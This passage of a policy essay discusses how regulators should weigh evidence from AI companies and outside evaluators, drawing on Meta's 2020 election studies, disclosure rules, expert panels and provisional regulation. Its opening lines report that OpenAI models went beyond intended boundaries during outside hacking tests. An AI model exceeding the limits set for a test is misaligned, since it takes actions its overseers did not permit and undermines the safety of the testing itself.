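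Testing itself can cause harm. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries during hacking tests by two outside partners. In a study for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the problem of measurement is also growing.

An illustrative calculation shows how much a short test can support. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If the capability exists, four days of testing would reveal it 30% of the time, and 20 days would reveal it 80% of the time. Either test would raise a false alarm 5% of the time.

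| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the result is right |
|---|---|---|
| Four days, capability found | 0.30 ÷ 0.05 = 6 | 86% |
| Four days, nothing found | 0.95 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.4 | 58% |
| Twenty days, capability found | 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16 | 94% |
| Twenty days, nothing found | 0.95 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 4.8 | 83% |

After four days of testing, a clean result from an honest evaluator is slightly weaker evidence than the interested source's favourable report in the first illustration, which had a ratio of 1.5. The evaluator's independence cannot make up for a test that would probably have missed the danger. If the test does find a danger, that is strong evidence even after a short test, provided that false alarms are rare.

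Rules can therefore rely on outside evaluators more safely when adding duties than when removing them. If an evaluator finds a danger, a regulator has good grounds to demand stronger safeguards, but finding none should not by itself exempt the company from other duties. The EU's Code of Practice already requires companies to give outside evaluators adequate time and access. A law could specify how much of each is required and give evaluators the right to publish their findings.

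The law also has to specify what happens when an evaluator finds the evidence insufficient. If the company may release the model anyway, it gains by giving evaluators little time and few documents. If the release has to wait, the company has a strong reason to cooperate, but an evaluator with poor methods could hold up a safe product indefinitely. One compromise would be to delay a release only when the company had withheld required access. If the evaluator had full access but the available tests could not answer the question, the company could release the model with temporary safeguards.

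## Safeguards proposed for evidence from interested parties

Outside evaluators can check a company's claims about its model, but they cannot correct every fault in evidence from interested parties. Readers may not know who paid for a study. A company may steer researchers towards a question that is harmless to it, or change its product while they are measuring it. People with a stake may sit on the expert panels that summarise the research for governments, and some important studies may never be done because nobody is required to do them. Reviewers have proposed a different safeguard for each fault, and journals, companies and governments have already tried several.

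### Disclosure of money and past ties

The simplest proposal is to make researchers state who funded them, who gave them data and which companies they have worked with. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspected that researchers who study technology often leave this out. Meta's research site lists more than a thousand recipients of its grants or fellowships, but a database search found only 472 publications in which outside academics acknowledged Meta's funding. This is only weak evidence of missing disclosures, because the number of recipients can't be compared directly with the number of publications.

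In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, the same group then checked 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals against public records. In 49% of them, at least one author had a tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft (a job, a grant or joint work) recent enough that the journal's rules required disclosure. Only 20% of the articles mentioned any tie. Of the 227 that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

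Of the articles handled by an academic editor, 35% had an editor with a recent industry tie, and none of the articles disclosed it. About 30% of the reviewers who had agreed to be named also had ties. The researchers estimate from these figures that only one article in five was free of industry ties at every stage, assuming that anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones.

These figures show how much information readers lacked, not how many articles were biased. The most common tie was earlier joint work with a company's employees, and a tie to any of the four companies counted, even if the article was about another company's platform. But public records miss many ties. When the researchers compared them with editors' CVs, the records revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Outsiders cannot easily recheck the results because the team has not released its dataset,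 which would identify individuals. The team does list its own ties, including a small Meta grant in 2018.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues doubt that most researchers hide their ties on purpose. Some acknowledged a company's funding in an article but declared no competing interests, apparently because they thought the money irrelevant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that journals ask authors, reviewers and editors about ties more than once, share a database of the answers, and retract articles whose authors fail to disclose ties.

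In 2026 more than 150 philosophers signed an open letter asking philosophy journals to require disclosure from authors with ties to the AI industry. Disclosure is harder to justify in philosophy because readers can check an argument without knowing who paid for it. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, a commentary on the letter, argues that funding can still affect which questions a philosopher raises and which objections get only a few sentences. The commentary supports the letter's main demand but says it goes too far in asking authors to disclose close personal relationships with company employees. It also argues that the Mellon Foundation, which dominates American humanities funding and prioritizes social justice, shapes research far more than AI companies do. The letter's call to disclose all external funding would also cover funders like Mellon.

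Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a result, but it does not correct the result or show whether the product is safe. Knowing who paid for the published antidepressant trials would not have revealed the unsuccessful trials that were never published. An honest list of authors on the glyphosate review would not have let readers check the unpublished studies it relied on.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

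Another safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data, much as drug companies register trials. Meta used both preregistration and outside partners as safeguards in a project on how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes during the 2020 US election.

Meta's researchers worked with 17 academics, and their first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". He added that, because the team had registered its plans, people could check that it "didn't hide any of the results".

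The project also had an independent observer, or rapporteur: Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who followed more than 500 hours of meetings. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he explained how far it met his conditions for independent research:

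| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| The company is not the only source of money | Meta paid for the research, though the academics took no pay from it |
| Researchers have the raw data | Meta kept data on individual users; the academics could check code and watch analyses on a shared screen |
| Researchers can learn from insiders how the platform works | They learned a great deal, but former employees doubted that Meta's staff would volunteer information |
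| Researchers guide the order of the work | Both sides agreed on it, but Meta guided the choice |

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project, confirms that Meta paid for recruitment, participants' fees and data collection. The academics had the final say on research design and on how to interpret the results, but Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds and did not let them invent and test new features that might reduce polarisation.

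The order of publication also suited the company. Meta's researchers recommended first finishing the experiments they thought least likely to show large effects. Those were also the quickest to analyse, so the recommendation does not prove manipulation. Clegg then cited the four papers as further evidence that there was little sign of Meta's platforms alone causing harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation. Wagner agreed that it went beyond the findings and said he knew of no serious scholar who blamed polarisation on social media alone.

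### The 63 emergency changes

One of the four papers reported an experiment that ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Randomly chosen Facebook users saw posts in reverse chronological order, while others kept the usual algorithmic feed. The change had no detectable effect on polarisation. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed, which made the algorithm appear to protect users from misinformation.

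But Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithm around the election, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible, and the paper did not report them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used another Meta dataset to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% in this period.

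For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, an algorithmic feed of the same length had about 59. If the emergency changes had reduced that number by 24%, the usual algorithm would have shown 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, which is 22% fewer than the chronological feed instead of 41% fewer. This estimate is rough, and the real correction could be larger or smaller, because Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy sources differently from the experiment, the two periods only partly overlap, and a comparison over time cannot prove that Meta's changes caused the fall.

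Preregistration did not prevent the problem because it held the researchers to a plan but did not require Meta to keep its product the same. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the changes to fitting factories with air filters only while somebody measures their pollution. The comparison describes the effect on the data well, but it also implies that Meta made the changes to improve the results, which nobody has shown. Meta had good reason to restrain inflammatory posts around a tense election even if nobody was studying its platform.

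Bak-Coleman and colleagues also call the measures secret, which is only partly right. According to *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024), the press had reported on emergency measures in October 2020, and a congressional committee later received the full list with dates. The public has seen descriptions of only 12, in a leaked committee memo that Jackson helped write. Meta withdrew some of these by early December, so even the emergency version of the algorithm changed during the experiment.

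The academics stand by their results. They had written in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different findings, and they say they warned that the picture was more complicated than Meta suggested. Meta says that it was open with the researchers about its actions at the time, and that it did not control the paper's conclusions. *Science* published an editorial to alert readers, although its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, thought that no correction was warranted. (Meta's and Thorp's comments come from a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.)

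If Meta told its academic partners about the changes, they share responsibility for not reporting them; otherwise, they could not have known what they were measuring. A rule requiring the company to keep a dated log of changes and the authors to publish it would work in either case. Outside tests of AI need the same rule, because a developer can adjust a model's filters during an evaluation.

### What an experiment without the company found

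*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), a later study of X, formerly Twitter, is a partial check on the Meta result. The researchers did not need the company's cooperation, because X already let users choose between a chronological and an algorithmic feed. In 2023 they paid nearly 5,000 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

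Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta study. This agreement is good evidence that Meta's involvement did not cause the null result. But switching it on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved some opinions to the right. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Polarisation did not change significantly in either direction.

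Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is switched off. The Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, so it could not have found such an effect. The results from X in 2023 may not apply to Facebook, a different platform with a different owner, but they do show that an honestly run, preregistered experiment can miss an effect because of what it was designed to test.

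Statistical standards can make a similar difference. In another of the 2020 election studies, people who left Facebook were less likely to vote for Trump. The result had a p-value of 0.015, below the usual limit of 0.05, but this rose to 0.076 when the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, so they did not count it as significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta had earlier published research on Facebook's benefits for well-being that accepted p-values below 0.1. The correction was sound practice, but preregistering each study separately would not prevent standards from differing between studies. A regulator could prevent this by setting one standard for evidence of harm and evidence of benefit.

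Working without the company limits the data researchers can collect, however. Gauthier and colleagues could record what people saw only if those people installed a browser extension, and 784 did so at the start. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want the law to give independent researchers access to company data, as the EU's Digital Services Act has begun to do for large platforms. They suggest secure "clean rooms", where researchers can analyse sensitive records without taking copies away, and independent boards to decide who gets access.

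### Keeping interested people off expert panels

Governments seldom read the original studies, so the people who summarise them have considerable influence. The conflict-of-interest rules for the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, created in 2025, became stricter during the negotiations. A June draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts. The final resolution (UN General Assembly, 2025) required them to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts when nominated, and to keep doing so if appointed.

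Disclosing a conflict of interest does not necessarily exclude someone. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists people from the private sector among the panel's 40 members. Conflicts can also be political. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that when the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert nominated by Russia.

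Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* argues that the panel has not yet established its independence, and reports that three high-income governments and a private fund with roots in technology wealth pay for its work. It describes how three other bodies handle experts' declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's form in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. A standing committee of the UN's climate panel reviews the forms in confidence. Experts may be more candid in a confidential form, but outsiders then have to trust the committee, and the *Industry Influence* study found so many undeclared ties only because it could compare declarations with public records.

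The *International AI Safety Report* has used a stricter rule. The experts who wrote its 2025 edition had no industry affiliation and had full control over the text. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but expert bodies still share members. Yoshua Bengio, who leads that report and helped draft the EU Code, also co-chairs the UN panel, so the panel's agreement with either document would not be fully independent.

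Excluding everyone who has ever had a tie to industry would leave few experts. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some time worked for a large technology company or received money from one. A more practical rule would bar current employees and recent recipients of company money, and require members to recuse themselves from decisions that affect their own associates. Recusal has to be enforced, however. Journals already expect editors to step aside when a recent co-author submits an article, yet in the *Industry Influence* study, 11% of the articles handled by industry-tied editors came from their own recent co-authors.

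Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, want a broader separation of public and private interests, with binding rules for dealings between governments and industry. They defined 27 patterns of "corporate capture" and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. One of the two most common types was "narrative capture", which includes the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

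The study is a useful catalogue of tactics but weak evidence of how well they work, because it counts what articles reported around four political events, and a widely covered tactic may have had no effect. Labelling an argument as capture also does not show that it is wrong, since some regulation does stifle innovation. The case for limiting industry's seats is stronger for committees that write binding definitions. Companies and consultancies hold most of the seats on the European committee for AI standards. Capping their share below half would stop them from outvoting everyone else, and their engineers could still explain what is feasible.

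Research funding also needs to be independent of industry. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want governments to pay for more independent research. They contrast the $43.8 billion that Meta spent on research and development in 2024 with $267 million in US federal grants for studying misinformation over four years. Most of Meta's spending goes on building products, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but a small fraction of that spending would still exceed the federal grants. Public agencies can also end up backing the same researchers as industry, because researchers whom companies have supported have longer publication records and so tend to win more grants. A pooled fund, like the one proposed for AI evaluators, would avoid this only if its managers looked beyond the best-known researchers.

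Separate funding would have done little to make the Meta project more independent, because the academics already refused the company's money and Meta's influence came from its control of the data and the platform.

### The case for a duty to produce evidence

Disclosure, preregistration and separation can improve a study, but they do not help if a company avoids doing it. Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the process rule will produce evidence.

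One paper lists 15 safeguards. For instance, developers would have to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, let outsiders assess them too, monitor the models after release and report serious incidents. Governments would set up research institutes and protect whistleblowers. Courts could compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, which none of the seven jurisdictions the paper examined in February 2025 allowed. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 have since put versions of several of these safeguards into effect.

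They argue that if a regulator demands independent proof of harm before it acts, a company with a dangerous product gains by withholding the data that would prove it. To take an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a type of model is dangerous, and a strict rule would cost $1 billion and prevent $5 billion of harm if it is. The rule's expected benefit is 10% of $5 billion, or $500 million, which is less than its cost, so the regulator does not impose it. A company that knows its model is dangerous will keep quiet to avoid the rule, and a company with a safe model gains nothing by proving it.

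Suppose a reporting duty would reveal whether the danger is real. The regulator would then impose the strict rule only if it is. There is a 10% chance of that, and the rule would then bring a net gain of $4 billion. The expected gain is $400 million, so the reporting duty is worth having if it costs less than that, even though the strict rule is not yet justified. Actual reports are less reliable and so less valuable, but the duty could cost far less than $400 million.

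If the chance of danger were 30%, the strict rule would have an expected benefit of $1.5 billion and the regulator would impose it at once. Companies with safe models would then have a strong reason to release their data. Who has an incentive to produce evidence therefore depends on what the regulator would do without it.

A duty to publish existing findings could also discourage companies from looking for harms. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a possible defect may help the other side in a lawsuit. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta employees told Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers against collecting sensitive data about children who used its virtual-reality devices. The employees also accused Meta of deleting evidence of harm, and Meta replied that any deletion would have been to protect minors' privacy.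 A law therefore has to require specific tests as well as disclosure of the results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that companies should at least have to disclose which experiments they run, even if the results stay private.

### The worry about rules based on weak evidence

Others fear that governments will regulate AI on too little evidence. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's stricter AI bill in 2024, he called for rules based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should not depart from existing law until they understood the "marginal risk", the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems. His firm invests in AI companies, but the worry is reasonable regardless. There was little public evidence for the restrictions on open-weight models that some people proposed in 2023, or for the US controls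 on Fable 5 in 2026.

Casper and colleagues defend process rules, not substantive restrictions like these. They argue that an unnecessary process rule does little damage, because it only makes some companies do extra paperwork. This is convincing for registration but less so for independent risk assessments, which are expensive and need scarce experts. They also point out that leading developers have already promised to carry out risk assessments, but that shows only that the duty is feasible.

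Their historical examples have a similar weakness, since the danger proved real and delay was harmful in all of them: tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. A fair estimate of how often early action is worthwhile would also have to include false alarms.

Another objection is that process rules lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is meant to work. That reply holds only if lawmakers read the information carefully. The citations on AI and biological weapons show that a weak study can gain authority just by being cited repeatedly. A duty to report results should therefore also set minimum standards for the tests, such as a comparison group.

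The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. In the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticised, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani asked for strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies. They also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though according to Casper and colleagues they gave regulators no particular role in these. Bommasani later became a lead writer of the report behind SB 53, and that report recommended transparency rules. Both sides also have reason to support a legal "safe harbour" for outside researchers. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid people to bypass a model's safeguards, but researchers have to try this to find out how well the safeguards work.

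### Provisional rules with a review date

A regulator with some evidence, but too little for a permanent rule, can adopt a provisional one. The rule takes effect immediately, and the regulator must renew, change or drop it by a fixed date. The regulator can also specify in advance what evidence would change the rule, as governments already do in some fiscal and disaster policies. People who disagree about how dangerous a technology is may still agree on what should happen if a particular test comes out badly.

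For example, a rule could require developers to run a laboratory trial before releasing the weights of a model with strong biological knowledge. If a trial showed that the model greatly helped novices, the developer would have to withhold the weights. If two trials of current models found no important benefit, the requirement would lapse. The rule would have to specify the size of the trials, because a small one, like the 2025 trial, can easily miss a real benefit.

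Provisional rules suit some decisions better than others. When an open-weight model could cause severe harm, there is an argument for restricting it before release, because a regulator can lift a restriction later but nobody can recall the model. But customers' loss of confidence after the controls on Fable 5 suggests that even temporary restrictions can do lasting damage.

A review date does little if nothing happens when the regulator misses it, as the US Environmental Protection Agency did with most of its pesticide reviews due in 2026. A company that dislikes a provisional rule can withhold data and wait if the rule expires automatically. But if the rule continues automatically, the regulator has little reason to hurry, and companies that benefit from it have no reason to complain.

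One way to deal with both problems is to let the rule expire on the review date only for companies that have supplied the evidence it required. A company that wanted to escape the rule would then have to help find out whether it was needed, and a competitor that refused to cooperate could not keep the rule in force for everyone else. The regulator would still need a deadline for deciding whether to renew the rule, and the power to renew it if the evidence showed a danger.
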